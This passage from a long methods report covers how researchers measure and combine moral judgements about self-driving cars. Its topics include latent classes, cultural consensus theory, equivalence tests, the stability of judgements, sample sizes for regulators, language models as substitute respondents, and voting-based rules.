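The types may be useful descriptions, but 70 interviews can't show how common each one is in either country. With an average of 23 people per type, a few unusual participants could also shift the boundaries between types. The claim that there are three types would be more convincing if the same ones appeared in a new sample.

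Rhim and colleagues later developed their work into a general account of how people judge these dilemmas. They predict that people from Eastern cultures will tend to combine a strong concern for others' welfare with the belief that the right action depends on the situation. They base this on a review of 139 studies with 30,230 people in 29 countries. The prediction needs testing because those studies measured general moral outlook, not judgements about self-driving cars.

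### Latent classes

A latent class model also sorts people, but it allows for doubt about where each person belongs. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden classes and that a person's probability of giving each answer depends on their class. The program uses everyone's answers to estimate the size of each class, its typical answers and the probability that each person belongs to it.

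Suppose there are two equally large classes. "Flexible" people approve with a probability of 0.9 of crossing the line, of speeding briefly and of passing with one metre of space. "Strict" people approve of each with a probability of 0.2. Dev approved of crossing the line but not of the other two. A flexible person would give these answers with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and a strict person with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The probability that Dev is strict is then:

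0.128 / (0.128 + 0.009) = 0.93

K-means would have put Dev in one group without giving any measure of doubt. The 7 per cent doubt is useful because, if many people in a survey can't be placed in a class with confidence, the survey probably has no clear classes.

Researchers usually choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as a model fits the answers better and rises with each extra number that must be estimated. Lower scores are better. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which compared people's ethical preferences for AI systems across countries, chose four classes because the four-class model had a lower BIC (12,147.85) than the three-class and five-class models.

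The BIC penalises extra classes, but it only compares the models that researchers try. The researchers in this study also tried a model in which preferences vary continuously from person to person, but it didn't give reliable results. That failure isn't evidence that people really come in four kinds. The researchers also chose the names of the classes, as they did in the Korean and Canadian study.

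### Q methodology

In Q methodology, people rank statements instead of rating cases. Aberystwyth University's *Q methodology as a useful method to research transport* describes how participants place statements on a grid in order of preference. The grid usually has room for a few statements at each end and more in the middle. A program then correlates each person's ranking with everyone else's and uses factor analysis to find a small number of typical rankings, each representing a shared viewpoint. Researchers interpret each viewpoint by looking at which statements its holders put at the ends of the grid.

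Ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways. *Development and classification of autonomous vehicle's ambiguous driving scenario*, for example, asked 548 users about 28 ambiguous driving situations and sorted the situations into four categories: moral, ethical, legal and utility-related. Q methodology swaps the rows and columns of the data table, so that it groups people who give similar answers.

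*A Study on the Users' Perception of Autonomous Vehicles using Q Methodology* (Lee and Ahn, 2020) asked 32 people in Korea to sort 34 statements and found four types of user: those who welcomed the technology, those who were persuaded by it, those who were dissatisfied with it and those who were anxious about accepting it. These are attitudes to the cars in general, so two people of the same type could still disagree about the cyclist. *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) is closer to ethics. It found five main viewpoints among scholars of AI ethics on machines that make moral decisions.

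The method can also show whether people in the same profession tend to share a viewpoint. *Transport stakeholders perceptions of Mobility as a Service* found three distinct viewpoints among 50 experts from 17 countries, including government representatives, consultants and academics. The experts ranked statements about combining different kinds of transport in one service.

Ranking forces people to say what matters most, which a questionnaire doesn't do if they can tick "very important" every time. But since everyone fills in the same grid, the method can't show that one person is stricter than another. Ana and Ben would rank the five manoeuvres the same way and be grouped under the same viewpoint, although Ana approves of four and Ben of one. Q studies also tend to use small samples chosen for variety, so they can show that a viewpoint exists but not what share of the public holds it.

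### Testing for one shared view

Cultural consensus theory assumes that everyone draws on the same set of answers but that some people know them better, whereas clustering assumes that people fall into groups. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed the theory in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often ask about customs without knowing the right answers. The method uses everyone's answers to estimate the shared answer to each question and how close each person is to the shared answers.

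The calculation starts with how often two people match. In the model, a person either knows the shared answer or guesses. Let D₁ and D₂ be the probabilities that two people know it. On a yes/no question, they match whenever both know the answer, and half of the time otherwise:

share of matches = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Turned round, this becomes:

D₁D₂ = 2 × share of matches − 1

Ben and Dev match on 80 per cent of cases, which gives 2(0.8) − 1 = 0.6. If they are equally close to the shared answers, each has a closeness of √0.6, or about 0.77. Each would know the shared answer in 77 per cent of cases and, counting lucky guesses, give it in 89 per cent. For questions with L possible answers, the first formula becomes (L × share of matches − 1) / (L − 1).

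Scoring how close each person is to the shared answers requires more than two people, because one pair's answers don't show which of the two is closer. In a larger group, each person appears in several pairs, so a program can find the scores that best fit all the pairs. It then estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. Without the answer key, the method produced scores that correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. It also gave the right answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton. A shared moral judgement may be mistaken in the same way, so closeness to the shared answers doesn't measure moral insight.

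To check whether there is one shared view, researchers break the table of corrected matches into separate patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. If everyone draws on one set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and every person's score should be positive. The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one.

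Some sets of answers fail this test. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones, and the first pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the second for only 8 per cent. But when 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the shares were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative scores. Romney and colleagues concluded that people there had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

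The four people in the invented table would also fail. Ana and Chloe's corrected match is 1 and Ben and Dev's is 0.6, but Ben's is −0.2 with both Ana and Chloe. Fitting one shared view to these figures would give Ben a negative score. Ana and Chloe may share one view and Ben and Dev another, though five cases are far too few to be sure.

Passing the test doesn't rule out a serious disagreement. Suppose 20 cyclists and 20 drivers answer 100 questions. Everyone gives the same answer to 90 easy ones, such as whether the car should stop for a child, and the two groups give opposite answers to the other 10. People in the same group match on every question, and people in different groups match on 90 per cent, so the corrected matches are 1 and 0.8. The first two eigenvalues are then 36 and 4, a ratio of nine to one. This is higher than the students' ratio, even though the groups disagree completely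 about ten questions. Researchers should run the test again on the difficult cases alone.

According to Romney and colleagues, the theory needs only nine people with an average closeness of 0.7 to settle at least 95 per cent of true/false questions with 99 per cent confidence. This holds only if a single shared view exists, and they warn that preferences need a different kind of model. The method therefore suits questions about custom, such as "Would drivers here expect the car to wait?", better than questions about what a person would like the car to do.

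### Why finding no difference doesn't show agreement

A study may find no significant difference between two groups because it is too small to detect one, so researchers need an equivalence test to show that the groups are alike. They first decide how large a difference would matter in practice, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In the usual version, the groups count as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

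Suppose cyclists rate crossing the solid line 0.3 points higher on average than regulators do, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than one point wouldn't matter. The conclusion depends on how many people took part:

| People in each group | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference at the 5% level | Equivalent within one point |
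|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1.3 to 1.9 | No | No |
| 140 | −0.2 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 1,250 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

In this study, 15 people per group are too few to show whether cyclists and regulators agree, while 1,250 per group are enough to detect a difference that is real but too small to matter. The smallest group of philosophers that Pflanzer and colleagues compared was closer in size to 15 than to 1,250.

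The limit of one point is a policy judgement, and researchers who set it after seeing the results could choose one wide enough to call almost any results equivalent. A regulator could help by saying in advance how much disagreement is acceptable for a rule.

Even a successful equivalence test compares only averages, which can hide differences between groups. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between self-driving cars that differed in price, accident risk, who was liable, whether the software could be personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. On average, whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices, but men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect drivers.

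### When a question means different things

Comparisons between countries assume that people in each country understood the question and used the rating scale in the same way. If Ana and Ben came from different countries, we couldn't tell from their ratings alone whether Ben's were lower because people in his country are stricter or because they avoid high numbers.

Driving habits may also differ. The phrase "crosses a solid line" describes a minor lapse where drivers do this every day, but it may suggest recklessness elsewhere. If Rhim and colleagues are right that people from Eastern cultures attach more weight to the situation, Korean participants may find a two-line crash story incomplete and fill in the missing details themselves. They would then be judging a slightly different crash from the one the Canadians judged.

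Statisticians use tests of measurement invariance to check whether a survey measures moral judgements in the same way in different countries. They first test whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in each country, and then whether people with the same underlying view give the same ratings wherever they live. If only the first condition holds, researchers can compare which manoeuvres people prefer, but not how strict two countries are.

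Researchers can also prevent some of these problems before the survey starts. A second translator can translate the questions back into the original language, and a few people in each country can explain aloud what they think each story says. Everyone can rate some clear-cut cases, such as a car that drives through a red light at speed. If Ben's compatriots rate even excellent driving two points lower than Ana's do, the gap probably comes from how the two groups use the scale.

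Researchers can also use cultural consensus theory to test for one shared view in each of two countries separately, and then in both together. If they find one in each country but not in the combined sample, the countries probably have different shared views. If they find none in one of the countries, either people there have no shared view to compare or the question was unclear to them.

### How often people agree with themselves

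People don't always give the same answer twice, and this limits how much agreement any survey can find. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each. They asked the same people again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, mostly by a small amount. One person in ten reversed their verdict on pushing a stranger off a footbridge, and one in five did so on another dilemma. According to a summary of the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), in an average of 14 per cent of cases people held a view in one week but not in the other.

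Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to these dilemmas were about as stable over time as their answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements. People who changed their minds did not seem to have done so for good reasons.

Studies of kidney transplants give more detail, using choices between two options like those in many surveys about self-driving cars. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on controversial cases.

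This puts a ceiling on measured agreement. Suppose two people hold exactly the same view of a controversial case, and each gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. In a survey that asks once, they will match with a probability of:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

If a survey finds that 76 per cent of pairs match, people might therefore agree completely but answer inconsistently. The corrected match would be 2(0.76) − 1 = 0.52, and each person's closeness to the shared answers would be only 0.72. In the uncontroversial cases, up to about 98 per cent of pairs could match. A single round of questions is thus least reliable in the cases that matter most for a rule.

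Romney and colleagues cite a study in which Boster asked Aguaruna people in the Amazon to name manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with the group were also the most consistent in their own answers when asked again.

*Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger kidney study, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, most often when each patient had several points in their favour. Statistical models of the same person's choices in different sessions also differed more as the time between sessions grew. Some people seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others changed in no clear pattern.

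Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers should respect a change in someone's judgement that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a record of choices, so they would have to ask people why their judgement changed. For a rule on passing cyclists, they could show participants their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

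Studies of self-driving cars could separate inconsistency from disagreement by repeating more of their questions. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch students to make 24 choices between actions a car could take. The actions differed in physical harm, legality and four other features. A model that gave these features the same weights for every student predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices. It could have missed the rest because students weighed the features differently, because they answered inconsistently, or because it left out features that mattered to them. The survey repeated at least one choice to check consistency, but one repeat would not be enough to tell these explanations apart.

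Inconsistency matters less for the average of a large group, because random changes mostly cancel out. If two thousand people each waver on crossing the solid line, the percentage in favour can still be nearly the same every week. Inconsistency matters much more when researchers sort individuals into types, because someone who is "flexible" on Monday may be "strict" by Friday.

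## Putting manufacturers, regulators and the public in one study

Nobody appears to have published a study in which manufacturers, regulators and the public answer the same moral questions about driving. Researchers have compared the public with people who work on self-driving cars, and have held small group discussions about the cars with citizens, but they hardly ever treat regulators as a separate group. A study of all three is feasible, although there are so few regulators that researchers would have to study them differently from the other two groups.

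### Experts and the public on the same survey

The closest attempt is by Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*. They gave 80 "experts" a shortened version of a survey they also ran with the public in Britain and the United States. About three-quarters of the experts had some role in developing self-driving cars, and the rest called themselves interested observers. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* reports public samples of 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States.

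| Share who agreed that ... | Experts | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cars should stick to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36% | 80% | 67% |
| the cars should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| other road users must be able to tell that a car is driving itself | 46% | 86% | 78% |
| the cars need the support of a clear majority of the public | 12% | 76% | 70% |
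| we have to accept that there will always be some road casualties | 46% | 77% | 69% |

With 80 experts, random error is about 11 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The choice of experts might explain part of the gaps. Tennant and colleagues recruited people they knew and people from specialist online forums, and almost 90 per cent of the experts were men. On average, the experts were about as enthusiastic about the technology as the keenest tenth of men in the public surveys. Comparing the other answers from these two groups would show how much of the gap comes from enthusiasm rather than from working in the field.

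The experts also disagreed with each other. On five questions, including one about sticking to the formal rules, between 35 and 45 per cent of them took each side. Developers and other experts only occasionally differed much, so their jobs don't explain most of this disagreement.

General statements may make the gap between experts and the public look wider than it is. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) asked the British public about particular cases involving a small self-driving bus. They analysed 1,502 responses, mostly from people recruited through Facebook. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10. They mostly agreed that the bus should not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist travelling at 14 mph just to avoid holding up traffic (7.7 on average). They agreed almost as strongly that it should cross the lines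 to avoid hitting a pedestrian who had stepped into the road (7.3).

Many of the 80 per cent who wanted the cars to obey the rules "in all situations" would therefore probably make an exception for the pedestrian. The experts may simply have thought of such exceptions sooner. A study of all three groups should include questions about particular cases, because people can seem to disagree about a principle when they are thinking of different cases.

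Other researchers have interviewed experts at length. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024), in *Bearing the weight*, describe their study as the first to examine what developers of these cars think about the ethics. *'That's just weird'* (2025) reports on experts responsible for designing, deploying and regulating the cars. These experts had complex opinions on whether a car should make life-and-death decisions, and some were in favour.

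### Values in the AI industry

An older survey about AI in general shows how to ask professionals and the public the same questions. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the American population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 people who worked on AI. After the removal of those who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

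Participants first chose the five most important of twelve values. They then rated values for specific uses of AI, such as helping a clinic diagnose patients or recommending films. Finally, they said which value should take priority when two conflicted, for example when a more accurate system would need more private data.

In the representative sample, 76 per cent chose safety as one of their five values. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They rated most values as less important than the public did. But all three groups put safety before autonomy and transparency when these conflicted. The clearest disagreement was over fairness versus performance, on which the public split almost evenly.

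Jakesch and colleagues tried to work out why the practitioners differed. Women and Black respondents generally rated the values as more important, and the practitioners included fewer of both, which explained about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52 per cent against 26), which explained about 27 per cent of their different view of fairness. Most of each gap remained unexplained, though some of it may come from recruiting practitioners through an open call on Twitter and a message on one large company's mailing lists.

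The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. But it shows why a study of driving should record people's politics, age and gender. Otherwise a difference between engineers and the public may only reflect the different proportions of men and women in the two groups.

### Professional drivers and what experts say about them

Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed four American lorry drivers and five people who drove for Uber or Lyft. They checked five claims from an earlier study of experts against the drivers' answers.

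The drivers agreed that self-driving vehicles would change transport and that employers should be open about their plans. Their answers were inconclusive on whether drivers could retrain in time and who should be responsible for helping them. They rejected the claim that driving jobs are "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", which had led experts to suggest that losing these jobs could be good. All nine found driving a positive experience overall, though one who drove for Uber while at college said doing it full time would be "an unimaginable hell".

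The interviews show that experts can be wrong about a group they describe, but nine interviews can't show what most drivers think, and the drivers and experts did not answer the same questions. The interviews were mostly about jobs, but the drivers also brought up situations from the road. One asked what a computer would do if the truck in front burst a tyre and scattered debris. Another complained that the people making rules had "never been in the truck". Researchers could address that complaint by asking drivers to help write the cases.

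### What changes when people discuss the cars

A survey records people's views before anyone has challenged them, but a Delphi panel lets experts reconsider theirs. They answer separately, a coordinator sends them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again, usually over several rounds. *Value dimensions of autonomous vehicle implementation through the Ethical Delphi* (2022) used this method to rank the values at stake in introducing self-driving vehicles. One of the groups of values it produced was "important but neglected".

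Panel members usually stay anonymous to each other, so a senior official can't silence a junior engineer. But people may still move their answers towards the panel's average just because they have seen it. A coordinator could test for this by showing half the panel the reasons but not the figures.

Citizens' dialogues bring people together in person. The British *CAV public acceptability dialogue* had a survey, an evening workshop, a full day that included a ride in a vehicle, and a half-day on barriers and solutions. A programme like this gives people time to think, but any change in their opinions may come from the ride as much as from the discussion.

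Reed and colleagues held two three-hour workshops in London with 15 people in total. At the start and the end, participants rated from 1 to 10 how convinced they were that self-driving services would benefit them and their community. In the first workshop, the average was 5.88 both times, but five of the eight participants changed their ratings, one from 5 to 8 and another from 4 to 2. In the second, the average rose from 6.71 to 7.29. One man in that workshop raised his rating from 6 to 8 but wrote that he now had concerns about the technology, so the ratings are at best a rough guide to participants' views.

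Workshop participants also took a stricter view of traffic law than survey respondents. One called the rules of the road almost "sacred", and most did not want the bus to enter a crossing on a red light to let an ambulance through. But someone who said the bus should not break the law then thought of a light stuck on red, where a bus that never broke the law would wait for ever.

These ratings measured enthusiasm, whereas Saarinen (2024), in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, recorded moral judgements before and after a discussion. He interviewed five people in Finland about five crash dilemmas, then brought them together for a 72-minute online discussion. He used discourse ethics, an approach associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a rule is right if everyone affected could accept it in a reasoned discussion.

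The five did not fully agree on any dilemma beforehand, but reached full agreement on three. They decided that the car should generally put its user at risk rather than other people, unless somebody else had created the danger by breaking the law. Nobody changed their mind about whether the car could swerve into a bystander to save several people, which left the group split three to two.

In the discussion of age, three people at first wanted the car to favour a child over an elderly person. Two of them changed their minds after another participant argued that a car able to rank people would require a database that invaded everyone's privacy. This was an objection to the technology, so it doesn't show that they came to value the two lives equally.

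Saarinen suggests that people favour the young mainly in surveys where they need not defend their answer. That might help explain why the Moral Machine found a strong preference for the young, but five people are far too few to show it. He also guided the group towards a common position, and participants gave their final answers in front of each other. Some may have agreed out of politeness. Others might have changed their answers even without the discussion, as people often do when researchers repeat a question.

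### A study for all three groups

A better study would give manufacturers, regulators and the public the same cases, let them answer in private before and after a discussion, and include people who don't take part in the discussion. The table shows one possible design, using the street with the cyclist.

| Task | What each person does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten vignettes | Rates what the car does from 1 to 10 and says whether the rules should allow it | Agreement on verdicts |
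| Reasons | Chooses the most important reason for each verdict | Agreement on principles |
| Six slider scenes | Places the car between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic, or makes it wait | Agreement on risk distribution |
| Decision-making | Says who should set the rule, and whether they would accept a result they disliked | Agreement on procedure |
| Predictions | Estimates what share of each other group would allow each manoeuvre | How well the groups understand each other |

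The vignettes would vary the delay, the passing distance and whether the line is solid. They would describe the risk of each manoeuvre but not its outcome, so that luck can't affect the ratings. Everyone would read the same ten vignettes, including two clear-cut cases to check that the groups use the scale the same way.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts about the reasons that should guide everyday manoeuvres, including overtaking cyclists. Part of the list of reasons could come from these interviews. The rest should come from cyclists and professional drivers, because otherwise the public could choose only among the experts' reasons.

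The predictions could reveal disagreements that people only imagine. Suppose 65 per cent of the public would let the car cross a solid line on an empty road to give a cyclist room, but engineers guess that only 30 per cent would. A manufacturer might then oppose a rule that its customers would accept. Jakesch and colleagues mention the opposite mistake, the false consensus effect, in which members of a uniform group assume that everyone else shares their opinion. Unlike the moral questions, the prediction questions have correct answers, so researchers can pay people for accuracy.

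A week later, half of the participants would discuss the hardest cases in mixed groups of six, and the other half would not. Everyone would then answer again in private. If "gap" means the difference between two groups' average ratings, the effect of discussion is:

effect = (fall in the gap with discussion) − (fall in the gap without discussion)

Suppose engineers and the public start two points apart on crossing the solid line. The gap shrinks to 1.2 points with discussion and to 1.8 without it. The effect of discussion is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

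People in the same discussion influence each other, so six of them provide less information than six people who never met. If the correlation between answers within a group of six is 0.1, the half of the study that holds discussions needs 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many people for the same precision. Facilitators should let members of the public speak first, since people may defer to engineers.

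### How many people to ask

The number depends on whether researchers want to find a difference or rule one out. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups of equal size, each group needs about:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The first number in the brackets sets the usual 5 per cent significance level. The second sets 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five studies would detect a real difference of the specified size. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63, which a small correction raises to 64. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 10-point scale, that difference is 1.25 points.

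Showing that two groups are alike takes more people. In an equivalence test with limits of m standard deviations either way, each group needs about:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

Limits of 0.3, or 0.75 points on the scale, require about 190 people per group if the groups have the same true average. Three groups make three pairs, and a common rule might require all three pairs to match. About 270 people per group would give at least an 80 per cent chance that all three tests succeed.

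Researchers could recruit that many members of the public in a day and, with the help of several companies, perhaps that many engineers. Regulators are the difficulty, because few officials in any country work on approving self-driving cars. A larger public sample makes up for some of the shortage:

| Aim | People per group, if equal | Regulators needed alongside 500 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
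| Detect a difference of half a standard deviation | 64 | 34 |
| Show sameness within 0.3 standard deviations | 190 | 117 |

Suppose a country has only 40 such officials and 30 take part. If researchers treat the 30 as a sample from a much larger population, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the officials' average and the public's will extend about 0.77 points either way. That exceeds the limit of 0.75, so the equivalence test would fail even if the two averages were identical.

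However, the 30 are three-quarters of all the officials there are. Statisticians allow for this with a finite population correction, which here halves the uncertainty about the regulators' average:

√[(40 − 30) / (40 − 1)] = 0.51

The interval then shrinks to about 0.42 points either way, and the test again has roughly 80 per cent power. The result would apply only to the 40 officials now in post, and only if the ten who declined think much like the rest. This may be enough for a rule that those officials will write.

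Inviting regulators from many countries would give a larger group but make it harder to separate the effects of their profession from those of their national laws. Thirty regulators are too few to split into a group that discusses the cases and a group that doesn't. Instead, they could all answer twice before the discussion and once after it, so that the first two sets of answers show how much their judgements change without discussion.

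### Answering for oneself or for the firm

Employees may give their company's answer instead of their own. They have good reason to be careful, because one Mercedes-Benz manager's remark about saving the person in the car drew press coverage. Regulators may report what the law requires when researchers want to know what they think it should require.

People in an industry may hold different values from those their companies publish. Fairness was missing from the company documents that Martinho and colleagues read, yet AI practitioners surveyed by Jakesch and colleagues chose it more often than the public did. The two studies covered different industries, so the contrast is only suggestive. Tennant and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the experts they surveyed rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate self-driving cars, compared with 30 per cent of the British public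 and 25 per cent of the American public. Evidently, not everyone developing the cars was arguing for companies to have as much freedom as possible.

The simplest remedy is to ask, for each case, both "What should the car do?" and "What would your organisation support?" An engineer's own judgement helps show whether people agree morally, and the company's position helps predict whether it will accept a rule. A university should hold the data and not publish results for individual firms.

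For the most sensitive questions, researchers can hide individual answers. Each employee secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the true share can still be calculated:

share who say yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 40 per cent say yes, the true share is 35 per cent. The die adds so much noise that the method needs more than twice as many people as a direct question would, which rules it out for regulators.

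### Language models as substitute respondents

With so few regulators available, researchers may be tempted to have a language model answer as one. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of people's answers in 20 existing sets of data, including the Moral Machine. Leaving aside an adjustment for each set of data, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even guess)

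A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing that people choose every option equally often scores 0. The best of the 45 models scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. Suppose 80 per cent of people would let a car overtake and 20 per cent would not. An even guess would be off by 30 percentage points. A model with a score of 40 would predict 62 per cent, which is off by 18 points. It would correctly identify the majority but make the public look much more divided than it is.

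The models predicted answers to ordinary opinion surveys better than answers to moral dilemmas. They also did worse when Hu and colleagues asked them to predict the answers of a particular group, especially one defined by religion or politics. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agreed, but worsened them on the most divisive questions, where a regulator most needs accurate figures.

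These models are now well over a year old, and the larger ones generally did better, so current models may score considerably higher. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found a similar trend across 75 model versions that made their own choices between Moral Machine crashes. The distance between a model's preferences and the average user's fell by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large.

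Models that reason at length before answering made choices closer to people's in the Moral Machine study, but extra reasoning made little difference in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, and a model can choose much as the average person does and still be poor at predicting how many people disagree. The Moral Machine comparison also used one worldwide average based mostly on Western users, so it can't show whether a model could stand in for a Japanese cyclist or a German official.

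Researchers can't check how well a model imitates regulators without answers from real regulators, which they lack. Models could still help them prepare. Researchers could run a model on each vignette hundreds of times to find details that readers might understand in different ways. They could also use it to estimate the public's answers and compare those estimates with the engineers' predictions. Hu and colleagues warn against replacing participants with models, because people from marginalised groups could lose a chance to influence decisions that affect them.

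## Turning shared judgements into a rule

Survey respondents judge a few dozen cases at most, but a self-driving car constantly encounters new ones. Turning their answers into a rule means extending them to cases no survey covered and combining the answers of people who disagree. Computer scientists have developed several ways to do both, but philosophers dispute whether the answers should count at all.

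### Estimating a person's weights from a few answers

A Moral Machine session had only 13 crashes, too few to show how much one user cared about each kind of character. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, filled the gaps with information from other users in the same country. They described each outcome by 18 general features, such as "young", "female" or "doctor". Each person gives every feature a weight, w, and the value of an outcome depends on who survives:

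value = w₁ × number of young people spared + w₂ × number of doctors spared + ...

The chance that a person chooses to swerve is calculated from the difference in value between the two outcomes, with the same formula that Sütfeld and colleagues used for drivers in virtual reality.

The model assumes that individual weights vary around a group average, and it estimates the average, the variation and each person's weights together. Suppose one user's own answers point to a weight of 2 for youth, with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1. In that user's country the average weight is 0.8, with a variance of 0.5. If we treat both as bell curves, the best estimate for this user counts each figure according to its precision:

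(2/1 + 0.8/0.5) / (1/1 + 1/0.5) = 1.2

To test the model, the researchers used the first eight answers from each user in a sample to predict the other five. The model did better than versions that left out either the individual weights or the group, and it improved as the researchers added more people. In a separate check, 1,727 American users took longer to decide on crashes in which the model gave the two outcomes similar values.

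However, the method makes unusual people look more typical than they are. The estimate for the user in the example is closer to the national average than to the user's own answers. This is reasonable for predicting choices, but a researcher who treated the estimated weights as people's actual views would overestimate how much people agree. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left open how to combine everyone's weights into one decision.

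### Voting before the emergency

A car has no time to consult anyone in an emergency. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, therefore proposed preparing the vote in advance, in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A program learns each voter's weights from these comparisons.
3. The program averages the weights of all voters.
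4. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the highest.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" describes a system, built from the answers of 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, for choosing what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. It was meant only for dilemmas that the car could not avoid and the law did not settle.

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. But they treat all disagreement as random variation around one shared set of weights, and real voters may have quite different weights.

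To test this simplification, the researchers simulated votes from the individual models. The average weights gave the same winner as the simulated vote 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging makes little difference to the outcome. The test can't show whether the simulated votes match how the real people would vote.

In a trial with artificial voters, the program found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4 per cent with 100. Moral Machine users had made only about 14 each, so there is reason to doubt that the program is as accurate with their answers. In a later project on sharing out donated food, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. A regulator might therefore learn more from a small panel that answers many questions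 than from a million website visitors who each answer a few.

### A rule that nobody holds

Averaging can also produce a rule that matches no voter's view. Suppose a self-driving car is behind a cyclist on a street with a solid line. It can wait and lose time, squeeze past inside its lane and leave the cyclist little room, or cross the line and break the law. Three people each divide 12 points between room for the cyclist, obeying the law and saving time. Each manoeuvre preserves two of these and scores the points given to them. Waiting leaves the cyclist room and obeys the law, so for Ela, one of the three, it scores 9 + 2 = 11.

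| | Room | Law | Time | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ela | 9 | 2 | 1 | Wait, cross, squeeze past |
| Finn | 4 | 1 | 7 | Cross, squeeze past, wait |
| Grace | 1 | 6 | 5 | Squeeze past, wait, cross |
| Average | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | Cross, wait, squeeze past |

None of the three people ranks the manoeuvres in the order shown in the bottom row. The whole order matters because the car can't always use the top-ranked manoeuvre. If oncoming traffic rules out crossing the line, the combined rule makes the car wait, although Finn and Grace would squeeze past. If the lane is too narrow to squeeze past, the car crosses the line, although Ela and Grace would wait.

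Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Two of the three people prefer waiting to crossing, two prefer squeezing past to waiting, and two prefer crossing to squeezing past, so whatever the car does, a majority would prefer something else. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Ela, Finn and Grace might still accept the averaged rule if they had agreed beforehand to average their points, but they would be agreeing on a procedure, not on what the car should do.

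### How minorities fare

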